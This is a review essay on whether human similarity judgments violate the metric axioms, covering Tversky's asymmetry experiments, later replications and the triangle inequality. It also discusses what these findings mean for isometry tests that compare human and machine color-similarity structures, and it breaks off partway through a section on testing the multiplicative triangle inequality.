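# Violations of the metric axioms in human similarity judgments, and what they mean for matching human and machine experience

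## Distance models of similarity and the isometry test

Psychologists usually measure how alike things seem by asking people to rate the similarity of every pair in a set of items, such as colors, faces or the names of countries. The standard analysis represents each item as a point in a space, and the less alike two items seem, the farther apart their points lie. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky challenged this practice, arguing that human similarity judgments do not obey the rules that any distance must obey.

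This dispute matters outside psychology because some philosophers and neuroscientists use the same geometry to describe conscious experience. On their view, the experience of red consists at least partly in being close to orange and far from green. A researcher who accepts this can try to compare the experiences of two people, or of a person and a machine, by checking whether the distances in one match the distances in the other. This test assumes that similarity between experiences can be represented as distance.

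### The metric axioms

A distance function d gives every pair of items a number, zero or more. To count as a distance it must also meet three conditions, the metric axioms, which Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, stated in this form:

- Minimality: d(a,b) ≥ d(a,a) = 0. A house is zero meters from itself, and no neighbor is nearer to it than that.
- Symmetry: d(a,b) = d(b,a). In a straight line, Oslo is as far from Rome as Rome is from Oslo.
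- Triangle inequality: d(a,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c). Going to work by way of the bakery is never shorter than the shortest route to work.

The metric axioms are obviously true of distances on a map, but applied to similarity they are empirical claims that could easily be false. Minimality implies that any object is as similar to itself as any other object is to itself. Symmetry implies that a copy resembles the original as much as the original resembles the copy. The triangle inequality implies that if a is very like b and b is very like c, then a and c cannot be very different. Tversky judged minimality "somewhat problematic", symmetry "apparently false" and the triangle inequality "hardly compelling". He supported the case against symmetry with experiments on semantic and perceptual items.

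Tversky also pointed out that the axioms are weak. A function that gives 0 to identical items and 1 to every other pair satisfies all of them. Because they are so easy to satisfy, violating them is a serious problem for a geometric model. Tversky reported a common opinion that spatial models suit colors and tones but not faces, countries or personalities. If that opinion is right, most of the research on the structure of experience has tested a favorable case for distance models, because it uses color.

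### From ratings to a map

Distance models start from a dissimilarity matrix, a table that records how differently a person or system treats the two items in every ordered pair. Multidimensional scaling turns this table into a map. It starts from a rough arrangement of points, measures how badly the distances between them fit the dissimilarities, and moves the points until no further small adjustment improves the fit. The "non-metric" version uses only the order of the dissimilarities, so a more dissimilar pair should end up farther apart, but it doesn't matter by how much.

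Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, did this with photographs of 120 animals, 120 fruits and 120 vegetables and a total of 605,019 judgments. Some participants had rated similarity from 0 to 10. Others learned that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme and rated how likely the animal in the other picture was to have it too. The enzyme question has a direction, so the answer from a to b can differ from the answer from b to a. Before scaling, the team removed any such difference with a formula:

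s(a,b) = √[ p(a,b) · p(b,a) / ( p(a,a) · p(b,b) ) ]

Here p(a,b) is the judged probability that the property carries over from a to b. Suppose this probability is 0.8 in one direction, 0.45 in the other, and 1 from each item to itself. The formula then gives a similarity of √0.36, or 0.6, in both directions. In 0.8% of the data, it gave a similarity above 1 because people had rated an item as less likely to share the enzyme with itself than with something else. The team attributed this to noise and set the self-ratings to 1.

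These steps are ordinary in data analysis, but they introduced symmetry and minimality into the data. Scaling also introduces the triangle inequality, because straight-line distances between points always satisfy it. A tidy map is therefore not evidence that the original judgments obeyed the axioms.

Nor is a distance on the map a similarity rating. To get from one to the other a researcher needs a linking function, the assumed rule that turns a distance into a similarity rating or a choice probability. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed one in 1987 that he expected to hold for any intelligent organism:

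similarity = exp(−distance)

Similarity falls exponentially with distance. Each unit of distance cuts it by the same proportion, from 1 at distance 0 to about 0.37 at distance 1 and about 0.14 at distance 2. Shepard had found this pattern for shapes, phonemes, Morse code signals and colors, and for colors he found it in pigeons as well as people. For the photographs, Marjieh and colleagues found that an exponential curve correlated at 0.96 with the data after they corrected for noise. Non-metric scaling assumes only that similarity falls as distance grows, so the exponential shape is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

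The choice of linking function changes the distances derived from the same similarity ratings. If dissimilarity is one minus similarity, two pairs with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 have distances of 0.2 and 0.6, so the items in the second pair are three times as far apart as those in the first. Under Shepard's law the distances are 0.22 and 0.92, a ratio of about four. Anyone who wants to compare exact distances across two systems has to settle which linking function to use first.

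### Quality spaces and what they are supposed to fix

A quality space arranges experienced qualities so that more similar ones are closer together. The best-studied one is for color. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* (Kob, 2023) describes it as a lopsided solid. Hue runs around a circle, with purple closing the gap between red and blue, while lightness increases up the vertical axis and saturation increases outward from gray. The solid is lopsided partly because yellows can be lighter than blues.

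Philosophers have built such spaces in two main ways, both of which Kleiner (2024) examines critically in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*. Austen Clark groups stimuli that a subject cannot tell apart into a single quality, then asks which of two qualities is more like a third. The answers give an order of similarity, which multidimensional scaling converts into a Euclidean map. David Rosenthal uses only discrimination. An experimenter varies a stimulus until the subject notices a change, and the distance between two qualities is the smallest number of just noticeable steps from one to the other.

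Kleiner objects that the numbers come from mathematical convenience. People experience one color as more like red than another color is, but nobody experiences two colors as being a certain number of steps apart. The objection has force against Clark's last step, which turns an order into a metric without any new data from the subject. Rosenthal's result is a metric almost by definition, because the smallest number of steps between neighbors cannot violate the triangle inequality. Both constructions make Tversky's violations hard to detect, even if they exist.

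Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, makes the boldest claim about how much a quality space settles about experience, namely that an experience's place in the space fully determines which experience it is, with no intrinsic quality left over. Lyre draws on Clark, who holds that orange is at best something like a reddish yellow, as similar to red as to yellow, and that its apparently intrinsic character is really relational. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* contains a version stated explicitly in terms of degrees, in which a shade of red is what it is because of how dissimilar it is to every other shade.

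Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, consider a milder hypothesis, that relations of similarity make up part of what an experience is like. In its modest form, the only relations a person experiences are those among qualities present at the time, such as the contrast between a red patch and a green one. In its stronger form, the whole space contributes to the experience of every quality in it, much as the blue dot on a phone map shows where the user is relative to everything else on the screen. Rosenthal instead ties qualities to a capacity for discrimination that can operate unconsciously, so a match between two spaces of his kind would not show whether either belongs to a conscious subject.

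Kleiner makes no such claim about what fixes experience. He argues that one can use mathematical structure to describe experiences without supposing that structure is all there is to them. Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, denies that structure is all there is to experience. Someone confined to a black-and-white room could learn every structural fact about seeing a rose and still not know what it is like to see one. In a note added in 2022, Chalmers nonetheless favors, as a matter of method, a science of consciousness that concentrates on structure.

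Few of these writers need exact distances. Lyre asks for a homomorphism from brain states to experiences, a mapping that preserves relations among the brain states but may send several of them to the same experience. Fleming and Shea say that a quality space need not be metric. Kob notes that a precise mathematical mapping is often not feasible. Kleiner goes further and argues that no one has yet justified assuming a structure-preserving map between experience and brain, because such a map presupposes the structures on both sides and explains neither. A proof that similarity is not a distance would therefore be less of a problem for all of them than for someone who compares two minds by matching exact numerical values.

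### The isometry test

An isometry is a one-to-one matching of two sets of items that leaves every distance unchanged. The isometry test is the proposal that two systems' experiences have the same structure if an isometry matches their quality spaces. The following example applies the test to three colors, using invented numbers.

A person rates red, orange and blue, and the researcher converts the ratings into distances:

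| Person | red | orange | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| orange | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| blue | 7 | 6 | 0 |

The zeros on the diagonal satisfy minimality, the two halves mirror each other as symmetry demands, and 7 is less than 2 + 6. The researcher then obtains distances for the machine's responses to the same three colors, from its answers or from its internal states, and hides which response belongs to which color:

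| Machine | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| y | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| z | 6 | 2 | 0 |

There are six ways to pair three colors with three responses. Pairing red with x, orange with y and blue with z matches a distance of 2 for the person with a distance of 7 for the machine, and the squared gaps between the distances add up to 42. Only pairing red with y, orange with z and blue with x makes every gap zero. This pairing is an isometry, so the machine passes the test.

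The researcher uncovers the labels only at this point. If y was the response to red, z to orange and x to blue, the colors correspond as expected. If y was the response to blue, the structures still match, but the machine's blue occupies the place of the person's red. Hiding the labels allows the test to detect such a swap.

If the machine's 2 were a 3, no isometry would exist, but the order of the three distances would be unchanged, so an ordinal comparison, which uses only that order, would still show a match. Doubling all the machine's distances would also rule out an isometry until someone rescaled the units. If all three colors lay 5 apart, all six pairings would preserve the distances, and structure alone would not distinguish red from blue. Lyre contrasts an equilateral triangle with three objects 3, 4 and 5 meters apart, where the distances alone are enough to identify each object.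 Kleiner gives the general criterion that structure is enough to identify every item only if no rearrangement of the items, apart from leaving them all in place, preserves the relations among them.

The closest laboratory equivalent of this test compares groups of people. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) collected similarity judgments on 93 colors from 426 people with typical color vision and 257 with color blindness. No participant judged more than 162 pairs, so the team pooled answers and compared groups. Trying every way to match one group's 93 colors to another's is impractical, so they used Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, an approximate search for the matching that makes the distances in the two sets agree best. Between random groups of 128 people with typical color vision, the search matched a color with itself 51% of the time on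 average, against 1.1% by chance, and the right color was among the top five candidates 94% of the time. The similarity structures of color-blind and typical participants did not align.

In that study, the team counted 4,371 possible pairs, treating red–orange and orange–red as the same pair. It also fitted points to the judgments and used the distances between those points as dissimilarities. The matrices it matched therefore satisfied the metric axioms regardless of how participants judged the colors, so they could not show the violations Tversky described.

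The same research group had already compared people with machines. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) gave two now superseded OpenAI language models the 93 colors as written codes and asked for similarity ratings. GPT-4's structure matched that of people with typical vision for 91.4% of the colors, and GPT-3.5's for 11.8%. LAB, a standard formula for color differences, matched only 4.3%, even though its distances correlated with the human ones at 0.71, close to GPT-4's 0.77. Matching without labels is therefore a stricter standard than correlation. The machine comparison pooled all 426 participants, which reduced noise in the human data, and it used averaged ratings instead of distances between fitted points. Because of these differences, the 91.4% here and the 51%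 found between people don't show that GPT-4 resembles people more than they resemble one another.

Passing the test shows that the machine's similarity structure matches the person's, but does not by itself show that the machine has experience. A file holding a copy of the person's table would pass perfectly. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, argues that language models' color similarities can match ours, but that it does not follow that they consciously see color. Lyre's theory would not settle whether the machine has experience, since it concerns which experience a conscious state is, not when a state is conscious. Even for humans, Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, find it unclear what, if anything, color similarity judgments reveal about the felt quality of color.

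Kawakita and colleagues treat a match between two people's similarity structures as necessary but not sufficient for the same experience. They add, as a conjecture, that people whose structures don't match must have different experiences, which is logically equivalent to saying that a match is necessary. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, also accept matching only as a necessary condition, although they defend a rival theory in which each experience has a structure of its own, independent of its relations to others. The test can therefore show at most that experiences differ, and a mismatch is only as reliable as the distances used to find it. If those distances depend on the order in which someone named two colors, a mismatch may reflect the questionnaire rather than a difference in experience.

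### Two uses of "distance"

The word "distance" has two meanings in this work. The first is the distance between items within one system, such as the distance between red and orange for one person. It is derived from that person's judgments or behavior, and Tversky wrote about this kind of distance. If people rate orange as more like red than red is like orange, no single number can represent both ratings.

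When researchers say that GPT-4 is closer to human color vision than GPT-3.5 is, they are comparing distances between whole systems. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance measures this by taking two complete dissimilarity matrices and returning one number for how badly they disagree under the best matching. This number is calculated, not judged by people, so whether it obeys the metric axioms is a mathematical question. Tversky's experiments bear only on the two matrices that go into the formula.

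## Asymmetry: when similarity depends on the direction of comparison

Tversky presented more data against symmetry than against any other metric axiom. He began with ordinary speech, in which people say that a son resembles his father and that an ellipse is like a circle, but the reversed sentences sound odd. In "a is similar to b", a is the subject and b is the referent, and Tversky proposed that people prefer the more salient item as the referent. An item's salience is its prominence, which can come from intensity, familiarity, good form or amount of information.

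He also made the stronger prediction that people would judge the less salient item to be more similar to the salient one than the other way round. He reasoned that people focus on the subject of the comparison, so features that only the subject has reduce the similarity more than features that only the other item has. Tversky and Gati give the example of a toy train in *Studies of Similarity*, a fuller account of some of the same experiments. A toy train is quite similar to a real train, which has most of its features, but a real train is less similar to a toy train because it has many features the toy lacks.

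### Tversky's experiments

Tversky assembled 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other, such as the USA and Mexico or Belgium and Luxembourg. A group of 69 Israeli students agreed with his ranking by more than two to one in all but one pair. Another 69 chose between "A is similar to B" and "B is similar to A", and in all 21 pairs most of them preferred the phrase with the less prominent country as the subject. For example, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse.

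Two further groups of 77 rated the same pairs on a 20-point scale. If one group rated how similar Poland was to the USSR, the other rated how similar the USSR was to Poland. Tversky and Gati found that ratings averaged 0.42 points higher when the prominent country was the referent (t(20) = 2.92, p < 0.01). North Korea's similarity to China averaged about 14.2, and China's similarity to North Korea 13.1. The gap was reversed in some pairs. Japan's similarity to the Philippines averaged 12.4, and the Philippines' similarity to Japan about 11.9. When two groups of 23 rated difference instead of similarity, they rated the prominent country 0.63 points more different from the other country than the other country was from it.

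Tversky repeated the design with 16 pairs of geometric figures. In eight pairs one figure had better form, and in the other eight one figure was more complex. For every pair, most of the 69 participants preferred the sentence with the more salient figure as the referent. Two other groups of 67 then rated how similar the left figure was to the right one, using booklets that differed only in which figure was on which side. (Tversky and Gati give 66 per group, which fits the published statistics better.) Ratings differed between the two orders by an average of 0.56 points in the predicted direction.

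Tversky and Yoav Cohen tested for asymmetry without using ratings. They showed 32 people pairs drawn from eight block letters, including E, F and B, on a noisy screen. Each letter appeared for about a millisecond, with 630 milliseconds between the left letter and the right one, and people pressed one of two keys to indicate whether the letters were identical. In each block of ten trials, one letter, which people knew in advance, served as the standard. Tversky treated the standard as the referent and assumed that a letter is more prominent than any letter it contains, as E contains F. This gave him 19 pairs. People wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of trials when the standard contained the other letter, and in 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard.

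Tversky also reanalyzed data on Morse code that Rothkopf had published in 1957. Rothkopf had played pairs of signals, from a set of 36, to 598 people and asked whether the two were the same. Tversky looked at the 555 comparisons between signals of different length. People answered "same" more often when the short signal came first in 336 of them, more often when the long signal came first in 181, and equally often in 38. The average gap was 3.3 percentage points, and it rose to 4.7 for the 195 comparisons in which the short signal formed part of the long one. Wish found a similar result in a 1967 experiment with signals of three tones each. People answered "same" more often with the short signal first in 241 of 386 comparisons and with the long signal first in 117, and the average gap was 5.9 points.

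### Wording, ratings and confusions

In Tversky's experiments, people preferred one wording of a comparison to the other, gave different similarity ratings in the two directions, and confused items more often in one order. All three findings are called asymmetry, but they support different conclusions.

The preference for one wording is by far the largest effect. Across the 21 pairs of countries, an average of 92% of people chose the sentence with the prominent country as the referent. But this preference is also the weakest evidence against symmetry. Gleitman and Partee (2020), in *Symmetry and Symmetrical Predicates*, compare "the bicycle is near the building" with "the building is near the bicycle". The second sentence sounds strange, even though the distance is the same in both directions. People can therefore strongly prefer one word order even when the relation they are describing is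 literally a distance.

Ratings are more direct evidence about the axiom, because researchers use them to fill a dissimilarity matrix. However, nobody in these experiments rated the same pair in both directions. The difference is between two groups' averages, so it cannot show that any individual gives asymmetric ratings. Each rating is also a response to a sentence, and people may interpret the sentence differently when the order of the countries is reversed, without finding the countries any more or less alike.

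Confusions avoid that difficulty, since nobody has to interpret a sentence that compares E with F. But people can find two things very alike without mistaking one for the other, so confusions cover only the closest similarities. They also depend on how ready people are to press the "same" key. Researchers had usually attributed asymmetric confusions to a habit of guessing some letters more than others. Tversky's procedure ruled this out because neither key stood for a particular letter, but people may still have been readier to answer "same" with some standards than with others.

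The Morse code data have another weakness as support for Tversky's theory. Rothkopf's listeners had no standard, so nothing in the task determined which signal was the subject. Tversky assumed that his theory was correct and that longer signals were more prominent, then inferred from the direction of the asymmetry that the first signal was the subject. If the asymmetry had gone the other way, the same reasoning would have made the first signal the referent. The data therefore show that order matters, but they could not have contradicted his explanation.

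### Reference points and familiarity

In 1975 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch reported asymmetries for much simpler items than countries. She held that perceptual categories form around reference points, or prototypes. Her reference points were multiples of 10, vertical, horizontal and diagonal lines, and focal colors such as pure red. Tversky recounts that people who filled in the blanks in sentences such as "___ is virtually ___" generally put the reference point second. They preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103".

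Rosch also fixed one item at the origin of a semicircular board and asked people to place a second item at a distance that represented how far apart the two felt. In all three domains, they placed the second item closer when the reference point was at the origin. For example, they placed off-red closer to pure red than they placed pure red to off-red. This is a bigger problem for a quality space than the result for countries, because color is supposed to be the domain where distance models work best, and people gave their answers as distances.

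Rosch attributed the asymmetry to the special role of prototypes, and Tversky to relative salience. The explanations differ for pairs without a prototype, such as two distorted versions of the same shape. Tversky's explanation predicts an asymmetry in these pairs too, if one version is more salient.

A small study, Johannesson's *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence* (1997), casts some doubt on the idea that pure colors are always the reference points. Johannesson asked eight colleagues and students to rate the similarity of all 72 ordered pairs of nine colors, which ran from magenta through pure red to orange, and estimated each color's prominence from the asymmetries. The scores did not peak at pure red and fall away on either side, as they should have if prominence depended mainly on being a focal color. Eight participants are too few to overturn Rosch's finding, but the result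 suggests that researchers cannot infer a color's prominence from its position in the color space.

Polk, Behensky and colleagues (2002), in *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli*, created an asymmetry in the laboratory. They used five greens and five blues, close enough in hue that none was an obvious prototype. People rated pairs of greens and pairs of blues from 0 to 9 in both orders, answering questions of the form "How similar is this patch to that one?" Then, in an unrelated task, they judged which of two patches of the same color was larger. Some colors appeared 110 times and others 11 times. Afterwards, everyone rated the original pairs again.

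Before the size task, the direction of comparison made no significant difference. After it, people rated a rarely seen color as more similar to a frequently seen one than the reverse. *The Role of Familiarity, Priming and Perception in Similarity Judgments* (Hiatt and Trafton, 2013), which reanalyzed the data, shows average ratings between about 4 and 5, so the gap was less than a point. The experimenters had excluded 10 of their 45 participants for inaccurate size judgments or lack of concentration.

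The hues were the same in both tests, so a difference in their visible features cannot explain why the asymmetry appeared. Polk and colleagues suggest that frequently seen colors have more stable representations, and they built a neural network that settled more easily into a stable pattern than into an unstable one. Hiatt and Trafton instead propose priming, in which a rare color brings a common one to mind more strongly than the reverse. Their model accounts for 99% of the variance, but they fitted it to the same averages it was supposed to explain. On either explanation, a few hundred trials of an irrelevant task can change a person's directed similarities. Two people with identical color vision could therefore produce different similarity matrices because they had recently seen different things.

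### How large the effect is, and how often it reappears

Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend Tversky's finding but had trouble reproducing it. In their first experiment, 84 students rated 12 pairs of animals and 12 pairs of countries on a 9-point scale, half of them in each direction. Five of the country pairs came from Tversky's study. Some students rated only these 24 pairs, and others rated them among pairs of tools, toys and beverages. Direction made almost no difference in either case. Naming the respect in which the items should be compared, as in "How similar is North Korea to China with respect to size?", did not help either.

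Their second experiment used 261 people and 30 varied pairs, from surgeon and butcher to brain and computer. They also asked some participants to list the features that came to mind. In similarity judgments, people listed more distinctive features for the subject than for the referent, an average of 57.1 against 51.1. This fits Tversky's claim that people concentrate on the subject, but the ratings showed no systematic asymmetry.

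One possible reason is that the pairs did not differ clearly enough in prominence. Tversky had measured prominence by asking people which item was more prominent and which wording they preferred, and the two measures agreed almost perfectly. When Aguilar and Medin asked the same two questions, the answers were barely related, and people put the more prominent item in the referent position only 61% of the time.

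An asymmetry finally appeared in a third experiment, in which the same people rated both directions, one immediately after the other. Aguilar and Medin used 12 pairs for which the measures of prominence did agree. Similarity ratings averaged 4.22 with the prominent item as the referent and 3.97 with it as the subject, and the difference was in the predicted direction for 9 of the 12 pairs. By their count, Tversky's effect had held for 15 of his 21 pairs, nearly the same proportion. But asking people a question and then immediately asking its reverse may suggest that the answers should differ, so the design could have produced some of the asymmetry.

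They also repeated a 1996 experiment in which Catrambone, Beike and Niedenthal found small asymmetries in comparisons of familiar and unfamiliar countries. With the same items and procedure, they found an asymmetry of less than a tenth of a point, which was not statistically significant.

The table below gives each rating gap as a share of its scale's range. A positive gap means that similarity ratings were higher when the prominent item was the referent.

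| Study and items | Who rated the two directions | Gap in points | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Gati, countries | different people | 0.42 | 2.2% |
| Tversky and Gati, figures | different people | 0.56 | 2.9% |
| Aguilar and Medin, countries and animals only: countries | different people | 0.09 | 1.1% |
| Aguilar and Medin, countries and animals only: animals | different people | 0.00 | 0.0% |
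| Aguilar and Medin, mixed list: countries | different people | −0.04 | −0.5% |
| Aguilar and Medin, mixed list: animals | different people | 0.07 | 0.9% |
| Aguilar and Medin, 30 varied pairs, ratings only | different people | −0.06 | −0.8% |
| Aguilar and Medin, 12 selected pairs | same people | 0.25 | 3.1% |

The studies conflict less than they appear to. An effect as large as Tversky's for countries would be only about 0.18 points on a 9-point scale. Aguilar and Medin's first experiment could easily have missed a gap that small, because it divided 84 people among four conditions, whereas Tversky had 154 people in two. The asymmetry in ratings is most likely real but amounts to 2 or 3% of the scale, and only when the items differ clearly in prominence, as Tversky's pairs were chosen to do. The average pair would show less. Tversky and Gati describe the effects as "relatively small" and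 accept symmetry as a good first approximation.

How much this matters for an isometry test depends on how far apart the distances are. Average ratings for the country pairs ran from about 3 to 17, so an error of half a point would leave most of that structure intact, but it can reverse the order of two pairs that are almost equally similar.

### Sentence structure as the source

Some linguists accept that direction changes the ratings but deny that similarity is asymmetric. In *Similar, and similar concepts*, Gleitman, Gleitman and colleagues (1996) reproduced the asymmetry in ratings with 20 predicates that people regard as symmetrical, including "equal" and "identical". If a is identical to b, then b is identical to a, so a difference in ratings between the two directions cannot establish that the relation itself is asymmetric.

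On their account, the asymmetry comes from the structure of the sentence. In "a is similar to b", the subject, a, is the figure, or the item under discussion. The referent, b, is the ground, or the fixed point that helps to locate it. They used nonsense words to separate the effect of sentence structure from that of knowledge about the items. People read "The zup is similar to the rif" and judged which of the two was more important, famous, old, big or immobile. On a scale from −1 for the zup to +1 for the rif, the averages were 0.45 for importance, 0.41 for age, 0.38 for both fame and size, and 0.15 for immobility. Since people knew nothing about either item, the preference for the rif must have come from its place in the sentence.

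With real countries, people also know which one is more prominent. "China is similar to North Korea" makes the less prominent country the reference point, and it seems less apt than the reverse even though the relation is symmetrical. Gleitman and Partee illustrate the same effect with "the least of the citizens is equal to the president", which has different implications from "the president is equal to the least of the citizens". In a preliminary survey for the 1996 experiments, people rated how symmetrical various predicates were on a scale from 1 to 5. "Similar" scored 3.94, the same as "near", while "equal" scored 4.89 and "inferior" 1.22.

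This is a convincing argument about the meaning of "similar", but it does not remove the rating gap. A researcher who fills a matrix by asking "How similar is a to b?" will still get different ratings for some pairs when the order is reversed. A remedy that follows from the argument is to ask how similar a and b are to each other. Tversky also expected symmetric answers to that question, because it gives people no reason to concentrate on one item. The two sides can therefore recommend the same questionnaire even though they disagree about why it works.

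Polk and colleagues' experiment narrows the disagreement a little. They asked the same form of question before and after the size task, and the asymmetry appeared only afterwards, so sentence structure alone cannot have produced it. Structure and familiarity together might have produced it, if people find a color they have seen 110 times a more natural ground than one they have seen 11 times.

### Asymmetry without a directed question

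Sentence structure explains the confusion data poorly, because people who press a key after hearing two Morse signals are not interpreting a sentence with one signal as subject and the other as referent. Gleitman and colleagues could reply that naming a standard, or presenting one item first, also creates a figure and a ground. But the asymmetry would then come from attention or memory rather than grammar, which would bring their explanation close to Tversky's.

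Another possibility is that the asymmetry in confusions belongs to single items, not to the relation between them. Johannesson tested a model that gives each pair of items one symmetric similarity and each item one level of prominence:

directed similarity from i to j = symmetric similarity of i and j × (prominence of j / prominence of i)

For Rothkopf's Morse code data, the average error of this model was 0.053, compared with 0.174 for a model that averaged the two directions. Some improvement was inevitable because the prominence values could be adjusted to fit the data. Still, the fit suggests that the underlying distance could be symmetric, with much of the asymmetry arising because some signals attract more "same" answers than others.

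Asymmetries also occur in ratings when the question doesn't specify a direction of comparison. Siedenburg, Jones-Mollerup and McAdams (2016), in *Acoustic and Categorical Dissimilarity of Musical Timbre*, played pairs of half-second tones to 24 musicians and asked, "How dissimilar are these two sounds?" Seven of the tones were recordings of familiar instruments, such as the trumpet and the marimba. The other seven were synthetic tones that an earlier group of musicians had rated as unfamiliar. Participants rated a recording and a synthetic tone as less dissimilar when the recording came first. Order had no reliable effect when both tones were recordings or both were synthetic.

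A second group of 24 musicians rated every pair in both orders, in a random sequence, with the same result. These ratings avoid the two main weaknesses of the country study because the same people judged both directions and the question named neither sound as the subject. However, listeners disagreed much more about the mixed pairs. The average correlation between two people's ratings was about 0.3 for these pairs, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for the other pairs in the first group, so the listeners may not all have been comparing the same properties.

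The direction of the effect is hard to reconcile with Tversky's account. If the first sound is the subject, as he concluded for Morse code, a familiar recording should seem less similar to a synthetic tone when the recording comes first, but the musicians rated the pair as more similar in that order. Treating the first sound as the referent would make the prediction fit, but the theory would then need an independent way to identify the subject when no sentence specifies it. *Well-Formed Stimuli Lead to Perceptual Asymmetries in Discrimination* adds evidence that order affects how well listeners can tell musical chords and rhythms apart, again in a task that involves no similarity sentence.

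Visual search gives some idea of how common large asymmetries are. People find a Q among O's faster than an O among Q's. *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* reports a test for this effect in 200 pairs of objects, and 27 of them (13.5%) showed a significant asymmetry. The statistical threshold was strict because so many pairs were tested, so the test probably missed smaller asymmetries.

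Kawakita and colleagues collected a large set of similarity judgments on 93 colors, but their analysis did not distinguish the two orders of a pair, so it cannot show whether similarity depends on the direction of comparison. Testing both orders takes longer. With 14 sounds, Siedenburg and colleagues needed 105 trials to present each pair once, including each sound with itself, and 196 to present every pair in both orders. For the 93 colors, the number of comparisons would rise from 4,371 to 8,649.

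## The triangle inequality and what a test of it must assume

Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other. When Tversky wrote, Cuba was similar to Russia because of their political ties. But Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Tversky adapted this example from the psychologist William James. It suggests that similarity can break the triangle inequality, because the distance from Jamaica to Russia seems greater than the distance from Jamaica to Cuba plus the distance from Cuba to Russia.

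Tversky reported no ratings for these countries. He concluded that models of similarity should not treat the triangle inequality as a cornerstone, but he did not claim to have refuted it. Symmetry is easier to test, because a researcher only has to check whether two ratings of the same pair differ. The triangle inequality compares one distance with the sum of two others, so testing it requires numbers that a researcher can meaningfully add. Tversky warned that researchers cannot readily refute it with ordinal data, which give only the order of the dissimilarities, or with interval data, in which equal gaps mean the same thing but the zero point is arbitrary.

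### How adding a constant removes a violation

Suppose someone's dissimilarities are 2 for Jamaica and Cuba, 3 for Cuba and Russia, and 9 for Jamaica and Russia. These numbers violate the inequality, since 9 is more than 2 + 3. Adding 4 to each gives 6, 7 and 13, which satisfy it, since 13 equals 6 + 7. The direct distance grew by 4, but the route through Cuba grew by 8 because it has two legs. Adding a large enough constant to every dissimilarity between distinct items therefore removes any violation. With ordinal data, a researcher can choose any numbers that are in the right order, and some of these will always satisfy the inequality.

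Researchers who use rating scales have to make a choice equivalent to adding a constant. In *Networks of Emotion Concepts*, Toivonen, Kivelä and colleagues (2012) asked 20 Finnish speakers to rate the similarity of 50 emotion words from 0 to 5. The scale had no value for identity, so the team set identity at 6 and defined distance as 1 − s/6, where s is the similarity rating. Suppose someone rates the similarity of feeling love to happiness at 3, of feeling love to missing someone at 3, and of happiness to missing someone at 0. The formula gives distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which satisfy the triangle inequality. Setting identity at 5 would give 0.4, 0.4 and 1, which violate it. The team recognized that where violations occur depends on the conversion, so they looked for the most unbalanced triplets instead.

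The size of the constant can still provide some evidence about the inequality. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, points out that the inequality is less plausible if satisfying it requires a constant that is large relative to the dissimilarities. The constant of 4 in the example is nearly as large as the average dissimilarity, 4.7. Adding it also makes the distances more alike, reducing the ratio of the longest to the shortest from 4.5 to about 2.2. As the constant grows, the distances become nearly equal, and an isometry test provides very little information.

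### A version of the inequality for similarities

Forty years after Tversky's paper, researchers had still not worked out what the triangle inequality implies for similarity ratings, according to Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*. They derived an answer from Shepard's law, under which similarity equals exp(−distance):

1. The triangle inequality says that d(a,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c).
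2. Reversing the signs gives −d(a,c) ≥ −d(a,b) − d(b,c).
3. Taking exponentials of both sides gives S(a,c) ≥ S(a,b) · S(b,c).

Yearsley and colleagues call the result the multiplicative triangle inequality. Under it, the third similarity must be at least the product of the other two. If a and b have a similarity of 0.7, and so do b and c, then a and c must have a similarity of at least 0.49, so a similarity of 0.3 would violate the inequality.

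That conclusion depends on the linking function. Some researchers use a Gaussian curve, exp(−d²), which falls slowly at first and then more steeply. The table applies three linking functions to the same similarities.

| Linking function | Distance for similarity 0.7 | Distance for similarity 0.3 | Minimum for S(a,c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| similarity = 1 − d | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| similarity = exp(−d) | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.49 |
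| similarity = exp(−d²) | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.24 |

Under Shepard's law, the two short distances add up to about 0.71, well below the third distance of 1.20, so the similarities violate the triangle inequality. Under the Gaussian curve, the short distances add up to 1.19, which is more than the third distance of 1.10, so the same similarities satisfy the inequality.

Yearsley and colleagues defend the exponential by arguing that the Gaussian suits items that people easily confuse even after long training, whereas their own participants saw distinct items once. This choice is reasonable, but some of the evidence for the exponential comes from studies like that of Marjieh and colleagues, which measured distance on scaled maps, where the triangle inequality always holds. A researcher who uses the exponential to test the inequality is therefore relying partly on evidence that other researchers obtained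 by assuming the inequality holds.

### Testing the multiplicative inequality

Yearsley and colleagues recruited 431 people online and assigned each to either 19 triplets of countries or 21 triplets of other items. The team chose triplets in which they expected two pairs to be similar and the third dissimilar, such as Mexico, the USA and Canada, or skyscraper, giraffe and zebra. Participants saw both items of a pair together and rated their similarity from 1 to 9. The team excluded people whose ratings varied too little or too much, which left 191 people for the countries and 197 for the other items. They then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

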